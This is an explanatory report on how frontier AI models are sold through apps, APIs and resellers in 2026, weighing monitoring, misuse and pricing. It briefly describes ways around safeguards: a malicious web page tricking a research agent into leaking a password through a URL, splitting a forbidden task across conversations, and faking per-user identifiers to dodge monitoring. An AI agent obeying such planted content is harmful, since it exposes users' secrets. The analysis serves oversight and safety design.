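# API-only or subscription access to the most capable AI models: monitoring, misuse and price

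## How access to the strongest models is sold

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest AI models on computers that they control or rent, and sell access to the models. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee to use a model in the company's own app (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini), up to some limit. The other common way to buy access is through an application programming interface, or API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. The company usually charges for these requests by the token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. The companies offer a few models only to customers they have vetted.

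The choice among these arrangements affects safety because the strongest models are also useful to attackers. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the general public, yet Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* warns that people could misuse the model to build bioweapons or mount wide-reaching cyberattacks. How a company sells such a model affects what misuse it can see and what an attacker has to pay or prove to get access. It also determines which ordinary people can use the model. Some people therefore want the strongest models to appear on a metered API first, while others want them in the companies' own apps first. Some advocate strict vetting, and others want wide access on ordinary plans. Judging between these positions requires knowing what happens to a request on each route.

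### A request through a subscription app

An office manager with forty supplier contracts might want to know which ones renew automatically. The manager subscribes to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*, and opens ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer jobs with documents and spreadsheets. The manager picks GPT-6.2 Astra from the menu, uploads the contracts and types the question.

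Before the question reaches the model, the app puts OpenAI's standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, in front of it. They cover how the model should behave and which tools it has. A user can add preferences, but OpenAI writes the base instructions. OpenAI also supplies the tools, such as web search and chart-making, using software that it chose and mostly runs itself.

An account with a login, and normally a payment card, identifies the manager. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* prohibits sharing logins, reselling access and extracting data automatically on the more expensive Pro plans, so in principle each account has only one user.

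Subscribers pay a flat fee for limited use. OpenAI can limit use over a five-hour window and over a week, and where both limits apply, a subscriber needs some allowance left in each to continue. The number of messages an allowance covers varies. OpenAI estimated that the five-hour allowance on Plus would cover 5 to 45 messages with the earlier GPT-6 Astra and 350 to 3,000 with its small model Luna. A subscriber who runs out can wait or, depending on the account, buy credits or pay for an instant reset.

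Afterwards, OpenAI stores the question, the files and the answer together on its servers, in the chat history of the manager's account.

### The same request through an API

Suppose the manager instead uses a contract-checking service sold by a small software firm. The firm's developer has registered with OpenAI and received an API key, a secret string that the firm's program attaches to every request. Each request also contains the name of the model, the developer's instructions and the text of a contract.

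Through the API, developers write the model's standing instructions and have considerable freedom in what they include. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, offers sample text that includes a line asking the model for no "unsolicited warnings, disclaimers, approval flows". OpenAI presents the line as a way to prevent needless pauses during a task, and it continues to monitor GPT-6 Astra when developers use it. Ordinary subscribers cannot write instructions at that level.

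Tools work differently too. The developer describes each one to the model: say, a function that looks up a supplier in the firm's database. When the model needs the lookup, it returns a structured message with the function's name and the details to search for. The firm's program runs the function on the firm's machines and sends back the result, with a tag that matches it to the call. OpenAI receives the call and the result, and has no direct view of what the program did in between. (It also sells ready-made tools, such as web search, for which it charges API customers by the call.)

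The key identifies the firm. It carries no information about the manager, unless the firm chooses to pass some on.

API limits apply per minute. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* reported that OpenAI's December 2025 model allowed 500 requests and 500,000 tokens a minute on the lowest tier, rising to 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens on the highest. Over five hours, the highest tier allows 4.5 million requests. The comparison with the Plus estimate of 5 to 45 messages is rough because that estimate is for a different, larger model, but the gap is too large for the choice of model to explain.

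Billing is plain arithmetic:

cost = (input tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × input price) + (output tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × output price)

Input costs less if the company still holds it in a cache (a temporary store) from an earlier request. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, citing OpenAI's announcement, that GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If each contract is 10,000 tokens long and the model produces 500 tokens of reasoning and answer about each, the forty contracts cost the firm $3.20 for input and $0.80 for output, or $4 in all. On Plus, the same job adds nothing to the monthly fee but uses some of the allowance.

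The firm keeps its own log and decides how much of it to show the manager. OpenAI may also keep a copy, for a period that depends on the model and the contract.

### Forms in between

Few customers in 2026 fit either pattern exactly. The simplest mixture is the usage credit, prepaid money that a subscriber spends on a model inside the company's own app. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains that Pro subscribers can use Fable 5.2 only in this way. The model appears in the same app and menu as the others, but every request costs money. Google sells AI credits to subscribers who reach their limits, and OpenAI has a similar scheme. Credits buy only usage and, in OpenAI's words, "do not add model access".

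When companies buy seats for their staff, the employer can control which models they use. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, the models available to members depend on their organisation's settings. Anthropic keeps Fable 5.2 off on Enterprise plans until an administrator turns it on, but after seven days it adds the model to every role that already has an older Fable, unless the administrator has opted out. Anthropic's premium seats include some Fable use, its standard seats require credits for it, and its usage-based Enterprise plans charge API rates for everything. Under OpenAI's rate card for large customers, employees use the ordinary ChatGPT app and the employer pays by the token. The rates for GPT-6 Astra are $10 and $50 per million tokens, which were also the model's API prices.

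Coding agents also combine features of apps and APIs. Programs such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code read a project's files, edit them and run commands, often on the user's own computer. The company that made the agent writes its instructions and defines its tools, as in an app, but the commands can run on a machine the company does not control, as with an API. Codex accepts two kinds of login for the same software. A programmer can sign in with a ChatGPT account and draw on that plan, or enter an API key and pay API prices, including a surcharge on very long inputs that the ChatGPT login avoids.

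Cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry resell other companies' models. A developer who uses GPT-6 Astra through Bedrock sends requests to an Amazon address, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, and pays Amazon. The price can be the same as buying directly from the model's maker. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price tracker from MapleHill Labs, listed Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure at OpenAI's own prices of $8 and $40 in November, with 10 per cent more for processing tied to a United States region.

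Other firms' products, such as the contract-checking service above, add another layer between the user and the model's maker. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that gives developers access to many models with one account. It charges its customers API rates, but people who have never paid it get $5 of credit every 30 days, according to Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra*. At that model's prices, $5 buys half a million tokens of input or 100,000 of output, so some people can make limited use of a model on an API for free. A request can also pass through several firms' services. For example, a person may type into one firm's app, which calls a gateway, which passes the request to a cloud platform or to the model's maker.

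Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* lists monthly API credits among the benefits of a $100 subscription, so a customer who signed up for an app may also use the API.

### Channel, billing and admission

By "API-only" release, people usually mean that developers access the model through their programs and pay per token. A company can decide separately who gets access, how they use the model, and how they are charged.

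A request reaches the model through a *channel*, which is the developer's own app, its API, a cloud platform or another firm's product. The channel determines who writes the standing instructions, who runs the tools and whose account the developer sees. *Billing* is flat or metered. *Admission* may be open to anyone who pays or limited to users who have shown who they are and what they want the model for.

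Most combinations of channel, billing and admission rule are on sale. Anthropic's Max plan offers Fable 5.2 through an app to anyone who pays a flat fee, up to a usage limit. The Pro plan differs only in billing. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a life sciences model, through the ChatGPT Work and Codex apps at $15 and $75 per million tokens, and only to organisations it has approved. GPT-6.2 Astra on the API is also billed by usage but requires no vetting. The only significant gap seems to be a flat-fee API. The closest option is the limited API credit included with Max.

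The three decisions can also change at different times. Google first gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders in late October 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that two weeks later Google let in subscribers to its top plan, paying developers and businesses. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the change for developers and consumers on the same day, 10 November. Google had relaxed its admission rule without opening the API before the app. OpenAI used much the same order for GPT-6 Astra in September. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra*, companies in its cybersecurity programme, which they must apply to join, were to get access before ChatGPT subscribers, the API and the cloud platforms.

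An argument for API-only release has to be split into its separate claims before anyone can test it. Making attackers pay for every token doesn't require an API, because an app can charge for usage through credits. Whether the company knows its customers depends on what it checks at sign-up, and a developer who signs up with an email address and a card has proved no more than a subscriber has. The API itself adds a developer between the model's maker and the users, and that developer chooses the instructions, the tools and who the users are.

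### Plans and prices in December 2026

The table gives the terms for each company's leading models. Prices for plans are per month, in US dollars.

| Model | Free plan | Lower-priced plan | Higher-priced plans | API, per million tokens (input / output) | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | Pro: usage credits only | Max ($100) and Ultra: up to half the weekly limit, then usage credits | $8 / $40 | Anyone who pays |
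| Claude Mythos 5.2 | No | No | No | Not on general sale | Approved partners |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not among the plans listed at launch | Plus ($20): in Work and Codex, within the plan's allowance | Pro ($100, $200 or $500): in Work and Codex, with a larger allowance | $8 / $40 | Anyone who pays |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | No | AI Pro ($19.99): in Google Search's AI Mode only | AI Ultra ($99.99 or $199.99): also in the Gemini app and the coding platform Antigravity | $4 / $20 | Anyone who pays |

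None of the three companies sells its best openly available model through the API alone. Fable 5.2 on the Pro plan comes closest in price, since the subscriber pays for each use, but that subscriber is still in Anthropic's app. The half-limit on Max and Ultra is a ceiling inside the weekly allowance and adds nothing to it: whatever a subscriber spends on Fable is gone for other models too, and Fable uses the allowance up faster. (For a limited time after the launch, Anthropic also gave eligible subscribers extra Fable use.)

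Mythos 5.2 is the exception in who can get access. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists it and Fable 5.2 as models subject to special rules because of their capabilities, including a default minimum of 30 days' data retention. These rules apply wherever Anthropic offers the models, including on cloud platforms.

Companies use similar names for different kinds of plans. Google's AI Pro costs $19.99, while OpenAI's Pro starts at $100 and is closer to Anthropic's Max or Google's AI Ultra. According to Google's *Get more out of Gemini*, AI Pro subscribers get a different model, Gemini 4 Neon, in the Gemini app and can use Carbon only when they search. Google charged $2 and $10 for Carbon through the API at its November release and set both rates to double on 1 December.

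Even a single subscription can include several levels of access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* directs users who want GPT-6.2 Astra to the Work and Codex menus. The ordinary chat window has GPT-6.2 under two settings, Instant and Thinking, which OpenAI is still rolling out. Plus subscribers could not use the earlier GPT-6 Astra in the chat window, and Notebookcheck reported a cap there of 50 messages a week on the $100 Pro plan and 200 on the $200 one.

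## The case for offering the strongest models through a metered API first

In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, then its strongest language model, only through an API. The case for doing the same with today's strongest models rests largely on the reasons OpenAI gave at the time, and on a theory that Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford later built around the example.

### OpenAI's reasons in 2020

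OpenAI had released its previous model, GPT-2, in stages. It eventually let people download the full weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let them run and alter the model on their own machines. In a later comment to a US government agency, OpenAI said it had seen no significant misuse during the staged release. GPT-3 was far more capable, and OpenAI did not release its weights.

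OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering its models through an API instead of releasing the weights. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except bigger companies could have used the weights, whereas small firms could afford an API. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by changing or ending a customer's access, which it could not do once people had downloaded the weights. OpenAI thought it was "inherently safer" to start with an API and widen access over time.

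Developers had to request a place in a private beta and pass a production review before launching an application. In the review, OpenAI asked how open-ended and how risky the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. Open-endedness counted against an application because a program that turns any prompt into unlimited text is useful to spammers. A developer could reduce the risk by filtering the output, capping its length or having a person check it. OpenAI said it would cut off applications that caused harm or had too few safeguards against misuse by their own users.

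### Shevlane's structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, turned this practice into a general approach. Under structured access, a developer controls how people interact with an AI system so that they can't use it harmfully or escape the restrictions by modifying or copying it. The developer can build restrictions into the software or into the procedure for getting access. For example, a company that doesn't want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and turn away those who want diagnoses.

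A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can let people use it without giving them a copy. Publishing only part of a system doesn't achieve this. Researchers at Microsoft once released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users who found substitute code online could run the full chatbot, while the rest couldn't use it at all.

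Shevlane also saw a benefit in having outside developers build on an API, because their applications are narrower than the model. For example, a developer could restrict a chatbot to mathematics questions by placing a few sample exchanges before each user's question, including one where the chatbot declines to discuss an election. OpenAI could monitor the prompts and, in theory, notice if the developer later loosened the restriction.

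### The argument, step by step

Nobody knows in advance everything that people will do with a new model, so its maker should begin with customers it can identify and control. API customers are registered organisations, and if one of them misuses the model, the maker can cut off its access by cancelling its key. New customers start with low usage limits that rise as they build up a payment record. Customers also pay for every request, so an attacker who tries a thousand wordings to get past the safeguards pays for a thousand answers, including the failures.

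The company can also admit a few customers, study what they do and then admit more. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, and Anthropic started in a similar way with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a model for finding software flaws. If the early customers have serious problems, the company can withdraw the model before most people depend on it.

Some evidence suggests that early monitoring was useful. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and roleplay of racist fantasies. It had capped the length of outputs because it feared long fake articles, but a pilot study found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. This is the company's own account, and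 it doesn't estimate how much misuse went undetected. Still, it is a fair example of a developer learning from a limited release that its first precautions were aimed at the wrong thing.

### When the alternative is a subscription

OpenAI and Shevlane both compared an API with publishing the model. A company choosing between an API and a subscription in 2026 keeps the weights either way, and with either it can monitor requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. Shevlane's argument about logins explicitly covers "an API or web interface", and GPT-3's approved users had a web interface as well as the API. The rules can also be the same for both, as they are for Anthropic's Covered Models.

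OpenAI's other two reasons don't favour an API over an app either. Subscriptions also bring in money, and they serve small businesses at least as well, since nobody has to write a program. Shevlane took seriously the criticism that structured access concentrates power in AI companies, and answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. The criticism applies to subscriptions too, because a company that sells them has the same power.

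Unlike a flat-fee plan, a metered API charges for each attempt, but the amounts are small. An attempt that uses 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output costs 5.6 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 and $40 per million tokens, so a thousand attempts cost $56. A Plus subscriber pays $20 a month but has to wait for the allowance to refill. At OpenAI's most generous estimate for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, 45 messages every five hours, a thousand messages would take more than four days even without the weekly limit. The API is therefore more expensive for an attacker making a thousand attempts, but much faster. Subscriptions can also include metered use, as Anthropic's Pro plan does with usage credits.

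An API gives weaker protection against copying than a subscription does. Shevlane recommended query quotas because a user can train a new model on an existing model's answers, a technique now usually called distillation. Subscription allowances are much tighter than the limits on a large API account.

The review of customers' products is the only argument in either text that clearly favours an API over an app. OpenAI's reviewers were wary of open-ended applications, and a general chat app is about as open-ended as an application can be. In 2021, according to Shevlane, OpenAI was still keen to stop developers from building open-ended chatbots with GPT-3. But the argument works only while the company reviews the products.

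### How the entry checks changed

OpenAI relaxed the checks in steps. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list, which OpenAI (2021) attributed to progress with its safeguards, but it still reviewed applications before they went live. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records two later changes. From 25 October 2022, developers could launch without waiting for approval once they had sent in a registration form with a two-sentence description and a screen recording of under two minutes, provided they followed the policies and passed on an identifier for each end user. On 9 November OpenAI stopped requiring registration and said it would rely on automated and manual monitoring. Three weeks later it released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT.

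OpenAI has since brought back part of the review. From 20 November 2026, it requires prior approval for any service that gives other people direct access to its models, which presumably includes gateways such as Vercel's. Applications that only use a model to power their features, such as a firm's contract-checking tool, are exempt.

Spending tiers partly replaced earlier ways of limiting how much new customers could use. *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces an older version of the tiers. A customer who had paid $5 could use $100 worth of the API a month. The top tier, with a limit of $10,000, required $1,000 in payments and at least 30 days since the first one, so an attacker couldn't reach it sooner by paying more.

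OpenAI has since dropped the waiting periods from its table. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, the three paid tiers in November 2026 were:

| Tier | Total credit purchases needed | Maximum use per month | Requests per minute, Astra models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | $5 | $500 | 5,000 |
| Launch | $100 | $5,000 | 10,000 |
| Grow | $500 | $200,000 | 15,000 |

The two lower spending limits hardly matter for a customer who pays in advance. The customer qualifies for Launch after buying $100 of credit, before reaching the $500 limit on Build, and likewise qualifies for Grow before reaching the limit on Launch. In principle, a new customer with $500 could reach the top tier on its first day.

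Anthropic, by contrast, stopped letting customers raise their rate limits by buying credit. In 2025 Anthropic's *Rate limits* listed four tiers, which customers reached by buying between $5 and $400 of credit. By late 2026 no deposit or purchase could move a customer up a tier, according to *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*. The company now sets tiers automatically from a customer's usage history and account standing, according to the current version of *Rate limits*. New organisations may start in an Evaluation tier, below the standard limits, as a precaution against fraud and abuse. Customers using at least half of their limits can ask for higher ones.

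Anthropic's arrangement fits the case for an API much better, since it allows customers more use after they have behaved normally for a while. But usage history is an imperfect sign of trustworthiness. An attacker can build a good history with innocent requests, and someone who steals a key also gets its owner's history.

### What an API customer must prove in 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that organisations would need to verify their identity to use some future models through the API. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* that verification required a government-issued ID and that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

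The rule was stricter by August 2026, when each person could verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes an identity check and a business check, and OpenAI may require either or both. The identity check requires a physical passport, driving licence or similar document and, if asked, a selfie. The business check requires the organisation's legal name, address and official documents. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number and how the organisation uses or plans to use the models, and may compare the answers with official records. The question about use loosely resembles the old production review, but it covers the organisation rather than each product it launches.

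OpenAI requires these checks only for certain products, features and models, and customers who fail keep the access they already have. Passing doesn't give access to every model, since OpenAI's *Changelog* lists some, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, that need separate approval. For most other purposes, an API customer needs little more than a working account and a means of payment.

Anthropic likewise requests identity or business verification "for a few use cases", according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. An individual needs a photo ID and perhaps a selfie, and someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reported that the checks began in April 2026 and that the privacy policy behind them covered Free, Pro and Max accounts but not Team, Enterprise or API customers.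 If that is right, some of Anthropic's subscribers had to prove more about themselves than its API customers did. The claim that API customers are named organisations describes what a company could require of them, but in 2026 companies often require less.

### Automation and the hidden end user

The main objection to an API-first release is that it starts with the channel best suited to automated misuse. A program with an API key can send requests all day unattended. On OpenAI's lowest paid tier, $5 in purchases now lets a customer send 5,000 requests a minute to an Astra model, ten times the limit eWeek reported a year earlier for an older model on the same tier.

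Companies do restrict how fast a customer's traffic can grow. In one guide, OpenAI advises customers sending more than a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50 per cent every 15 minutes. At that pace, a customer could still go from one million to forty million tokens a minute in about two and a half hours. OpenAI seems aware of the danger, since in the same guide it tells API customers to be careful about offering programmatic access or bulk processing to their own users, and to consider reserving them for trusted ones.

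An API can also hide the person who makes a request. Suppose a user of the contract-checking service asks it how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The request reaches OpenAI under the firm's key, along with requests from all the firm's other users. If OpenAI can't tell the users apart, it can either block the whole firm or let the user carry on. OpenRouter resells access to many models, and its guide *User tracking* warns customers that one user's violation can affect their entire account for this reason.

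Defenders of the API reply that an AI company can require its customers to send an identifier for each user. The customer hashes the user's email address or account number, which means running it through a calculation that always gives the same string for the same input but is hard to reverse. It then attaches the string to every request from that user. OpenAI can then see that forty suspicious requests came from one person without learning who the person is. Identifiers can also pass through a chain of intermediaries. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that the company's gateway forwards them to OpenAI and Anthropic even when a cloud platform runs the model.

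OpenAI can use an identifier to act against a single user. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how this worked for GPT-5, mainly for risky biology and chemistry. OpenAI could delay answers to a suspicious user while it ran more checks. If it was highly confident of a violation, it permanently blocked the identifier from the model. If an organisation as a whole kept making high-risk requests, OpenAI returned errors and sent a warning. If the requests continued, it cut off the organisation's access, usually after seven days.

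A blocked user can often register with the firm again under another email address and get a new identifier, so OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that the company's customers require users to log in. It notes that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests warning, slowing down or suspending users who repeatedly break the rules. An older version of Anthropic's commercial terms also obliged customers to make reasonable efforts to keep their users within its policy, and to answer reasonable requests for information.

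However, OpenAI only recommends the identifiers and Anthropic makes them optional; neither generally requires them. OpenAI's 2022 registration form made them a condition of launching, and the company could restore that condition for its strongest models. Honest firms would have good reason to comply, since identifiers protect them from losing service over one bad user. But a customer who is the attacker would invent a new identifier for every request. Ten thousand requests from one program would then seem to come from ten thousand people, and OpenAI would have only the key, the payment details and the requests themselves as evidence.

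## The case for releasing in the company's own subscription products first

A company worried about automated misuse and hidden end users can release a model in its own products first. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, its strongest model at the time. On 23 April 2026, paying users got the model in ChatGPT and Codex, but most API customers had to wait. OpenAI's stated reason, in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), was that "API deployments require different safeguards".

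The safety argument for this order is that a company controls most of what surrounds the model in its own app. It can release the model there once the safeguards for that app are ready, while it keeps working on the safeguards for customers who will build the model into their own software.

### What a company controls in its own app

Because OpenAI writes ChatGPT's standing instructions, it can change them for every user at once. This matters most for agents, which can act on a user's computer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's risks and safeguards, describes two policies on when the model must ask the user before acting. OpenAI sets the policy for high-risk actions, but API developers can customise the other one, so a firm can have the model ask less often.

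A company can remove some risks altogether by choosing which tools its model can use. OpenAI's deep research agent searches the web and writes long reports. A malicious web page might trick such an agent into putting a user's password into a web address and opening it, which would send the password to the attacker. OpenAI therefore prevented the agent from making up addresses and visiting them, according to its *Deep Research System Card* (2025). Any code the agent wrote ran in an isolated environment with no internet connection. API customers have more choice and can connect the model to web search, their own files or remote servers, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research*. ChatGPT also clarifies and rewrites a user's request before the research begins, whereas API developers have to build those steps themselves or do without them.

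In ChatGPT, OpenAI has the whole conversation and can compare it with the account's earlier ones. An API developer decides how much of a conversation to send with each request and can edit the earlier turns. An attacker could therefore split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces and send each as a new conversation. OpenAI might still connect the pieces through the API key, but a busy firm's key covers requests from all its users.

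API customers already have much higher rate limits than subscribers, and they also get options for larger jobs. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it planned to let API customers run large batches of requests at half price and give the model up to a million tokens at a time, compared with 400,000 in Codex.

These controls have become less complete. Codex can run commands on the user's own machine, and some people use a subscription login to run outside software. According to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), ChatGPT users have been able since February 2026 to connect deep research to any app or any server that supports MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside tools. OpenAI has also made some of the app's controls available through the API. In September 2026 it began testing an Agents API, which runs a customer's agent inside the same managed software as Codex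 and can host the environment where the agent works. Customers can still add their own tools, but OpenAI supplies much more of the system around the model than it does for an ordinary API request.

An app-first release also reaches many people at once. GPT-3 began with a private beta, whereas GPT-5.5 went to paying subscribers in general, and in Codex even to those on Go, one of the cheaper plans. If a safeguard had failed, many people could have exploited the failure on the first day.

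### The one-day gap for GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in its API on 24 April, one day after launching it to subscribers, so it can't have learned much from their use. It had published the API prices at launch ($5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens), so it evidently expected to open the API soon.

The system card gives some idea of what OpenAI was finishing. On 24 April, OpenAI added several paragraphs about the API to the 23 April version's passage on how it deals with accounts that its cybersecurity monitors flag. The new paragraphs cover the optional identifiers for end users, which OpenAI had already used with GPT-5, and arrangements with customers who do a lot of cybersecurity work or sell coding tools. Under some of these arrangements, OpenAI would keep content that its classifiers flagged as a severe risk so that its staff could investigate. Under others,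 customers would share intelligence about threats with OpenAI.

OpenAI said it was "continuing our existing safety posture" for most customers, those with little cybersecurity traffic, so the main addition was its arrangements with particular customers. These presumably took longer than a day to negotiate, so OpenAI must have begun before the launch. The gap most likely arose because the app was ready slightly earlier and OpenAI didn't want to hold it back.

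Some businesses used GPT-5.5 before any ordinary subscriber did. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, and its announcement includes praise from several. Brandon White of Axiom Bio, a drug-discovery company, described using the model in the company's own software to reason over large biochemical datasets. Michael Truell of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, compared its performance with GPT-5.4's on the long tasks that Cursor's users delegate. So OpenAI was already letting selected companies run the model roughly as an API customer would, and on 23 April it withheld only general API access.

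The claim that the API needs different safeguards has support beyond this launch. In late 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* still described the API's safeguards as different from those in Codex. A firm that sends no user identifiers can temporarily lose access to the most capable cybersecurity models because of one suspicious user. OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests from customers with zero data retention, a contract term under which it doesn't keep their prompts and answers. Subscribers' accounts rarely present either problem, since each normally belongs to one person and OpenAI stores the chats. But a company could finish both sets of safeguards before releasing the model anywhere.

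### The longer delays before it

OpenAI launched deep research in ChatGPT on 2 February 2025, at first only for subscribers to its expensive Pro plan. The API version followed nearly five months later, in late June. OpenAI's *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3* lists the larger of the two API models at $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

OpenAI said its persuasion research was separate from its decision about the API, according to a correction by TechCrunch. News reports had at first connected the delay with persuasion, and the original system card suggested that OpenAI was keeping the model out of the API while it reconsidered how to test whether AI could change people's beliefs on a large scale. The company said it had worded the card incorrectly, and the persuasion section of the corrected version doesn't mention the API.

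The test results wouldn't have been a strong reason for the delay anyway. OpenAI had people rate its models' arguments against arguments people had posted on Reddit. Deep research did better than roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the human responses, but so did the other models tested. In another test, a model had to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word without making it suspicious. Deep research succeeded 24 per cent of the time, less often than GPT-4o itself, which OpenAI already sold through the API.

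However, one argument in the corrected card does depend on whether people use the model through ChatGPT or an API. OpenAI considered deep research a poor tool for mass persuasion partly because it was slow and had "low rate limits". OpenAI sets those limits, and they would normally be higher on an API. The risk was therefore not quite the same in ChatGPT as on the API, although, as OpenAI pointed out, an operator of fake accounts might still prefer a cheaper model.

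OpenAI used the early weeks in the app to carry out more human and automated testing of deep research before offering it beyond the Pro plan, and it published the system card on 25 February. But the limited launch also meant that the public learned about the risks later. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *We're in Deep Research* that OpenAI thought it owed a safety disclosure when Plus, free or API users got a model, but not when only Pro subscribers did. Mowshowitz thought this went against the spirit of the commitments AI companies had made to governments about significant public releases. A company that starts with a small group of subscribers can easily treat the launch as a test when that is convenient, even though it is charging for the product.

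The API delay for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was shorter, and the risk was clearer. OpenAI released the model to paid ChatGPT subscribers on 5 February 2026, everywhere they could use Codex. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) said only that the company was "working to safely enable API access soon". The model was the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which classifies dangerous capabilities. A High rating, second only to Critical, means that a model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", according to the definition quoted in Quartz.

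OpenAI didn't expressly attribute the delay to the rating in its announcement. Fortune's *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* did link the two, reporting that full API access "would allow the model to be automated at scale". In *When is gpt-5.3-codex available in the API*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer asked how using the model through the API differed from using it any other way. Another suggested that an API would let people send many requests at once and search for software flaws on a large scale.

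On 9 February OpenAI began rolling the model out in phases to a small set of API customers, which put it in the coding tools Cursor, VS Code and GitHub Copilot. General access through the API followed in late February. Neowin's *OpenAI's latest GPT-5.3-Codex and audio models now on Microsoft Foundry* reported that the model had arrived on Microsoft's cloud platform together with audio models that OpenAI had announced on 23 February. The delay for most API customers therefore seems to have been a little under three weeks.

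### Safety or commercial advantage

Holding back the API can also help a company win users. Cursor sells a coding tool that runs on models from other companies, and OpenAI's Codex competes with it. If OpenAI's newest coding model is available only in Codex, a programmer who wants it has to use Codex, and may stay there after Cursor gets the model. But OpenAI began letting Cursor offer GPT-5.3-Codex after four days. Rivals outside the first group to get the model had to wait for general access.

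OpenAI had reason to want a head start for its own products. The Next Web's report on the GPT-5.5 launch described a company losing business customers to Anthropic, whose annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI was also planning to combine ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser in a single desktop app. This doesn't show that it delayed the API for commercial reasons, and the same article suggests that doing so was risky for a company trying to win back business customers. Businesses that build on the API had to wait, and some might have bought from a competitor. The one-day delay for GPT-5.5 was too short to bring OpenAI many users or lose it many customers.

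If risk alone had determined the delays, the more dangerous models should have waited longer. They didn't:

| Release | In the app | On the API | Delay | Highest risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | Late June 2025 | Nearly five months | Medium |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Late February 2026 (selected customers from 9 February) | Under three weeks | High |
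| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | One day | High |

GPT-5.5 was also the better attacker of the two High-rated models, completing 14 of 15 attack scenarios in OpenAI's tests on simulated networks, compared with 12 for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.2-Codex, an earlier coding model, didn't reach the High level, but OpenAI still released it to paid ChatGPT users first and told API customers to expect it "in the coming weeks". OpenAI said it was planning the release with future, more capable models in mind.

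Safety work could reasonably explain the shrinking delays, because safeguards built for one model can protect the next. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, told reporters at the GPT-5.5 launch that the company had been improving its cybersecurity safeguards for months, according to Quartz. OpenAI may already have done much of the work for the API by April. It may also have delayed the API release of deep research for reasons that had little to do with safety or competition. Deep research used a lot of computing power, and OpenAI had to turn a ChatGPT feature into something developers could build on.

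OpenAI doesn't always put its own app first. According to OpenAI (2026), it released GPT-6.1 Sol through the API on 29 September 2026 and began offering it in ChatGPT and Codex the same day, starting with Pro subscribers and extending it to Plus and business plans. API customers could therefore use the model before some subscribers. A month later, OpenAI began giving eligible Pro and Business subscribers up to $500 a month in free API credits, which is hard to reconcile with a general strategy of keeping people away from the API. OpenAI may still have wanted to give particular products a head start.

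Who gets access during a delay would be better evidence of a company's motive. If the motive is safety, the company should be willing to admit API customers who have verified their identity, send user identifiers and let it investigate flagged content, even if they compete with its app. If it admits such customers but excludes its competitors, a commercial motive becomes much more likely. Letting Cursor offer GPT-5.3-Codex after four days therefore counts in OpenAI's favour. Cursor's early access to GPT-5.5 also counts slightly, but testing a model is worth less to Cursor than being able to sell it from the first day.

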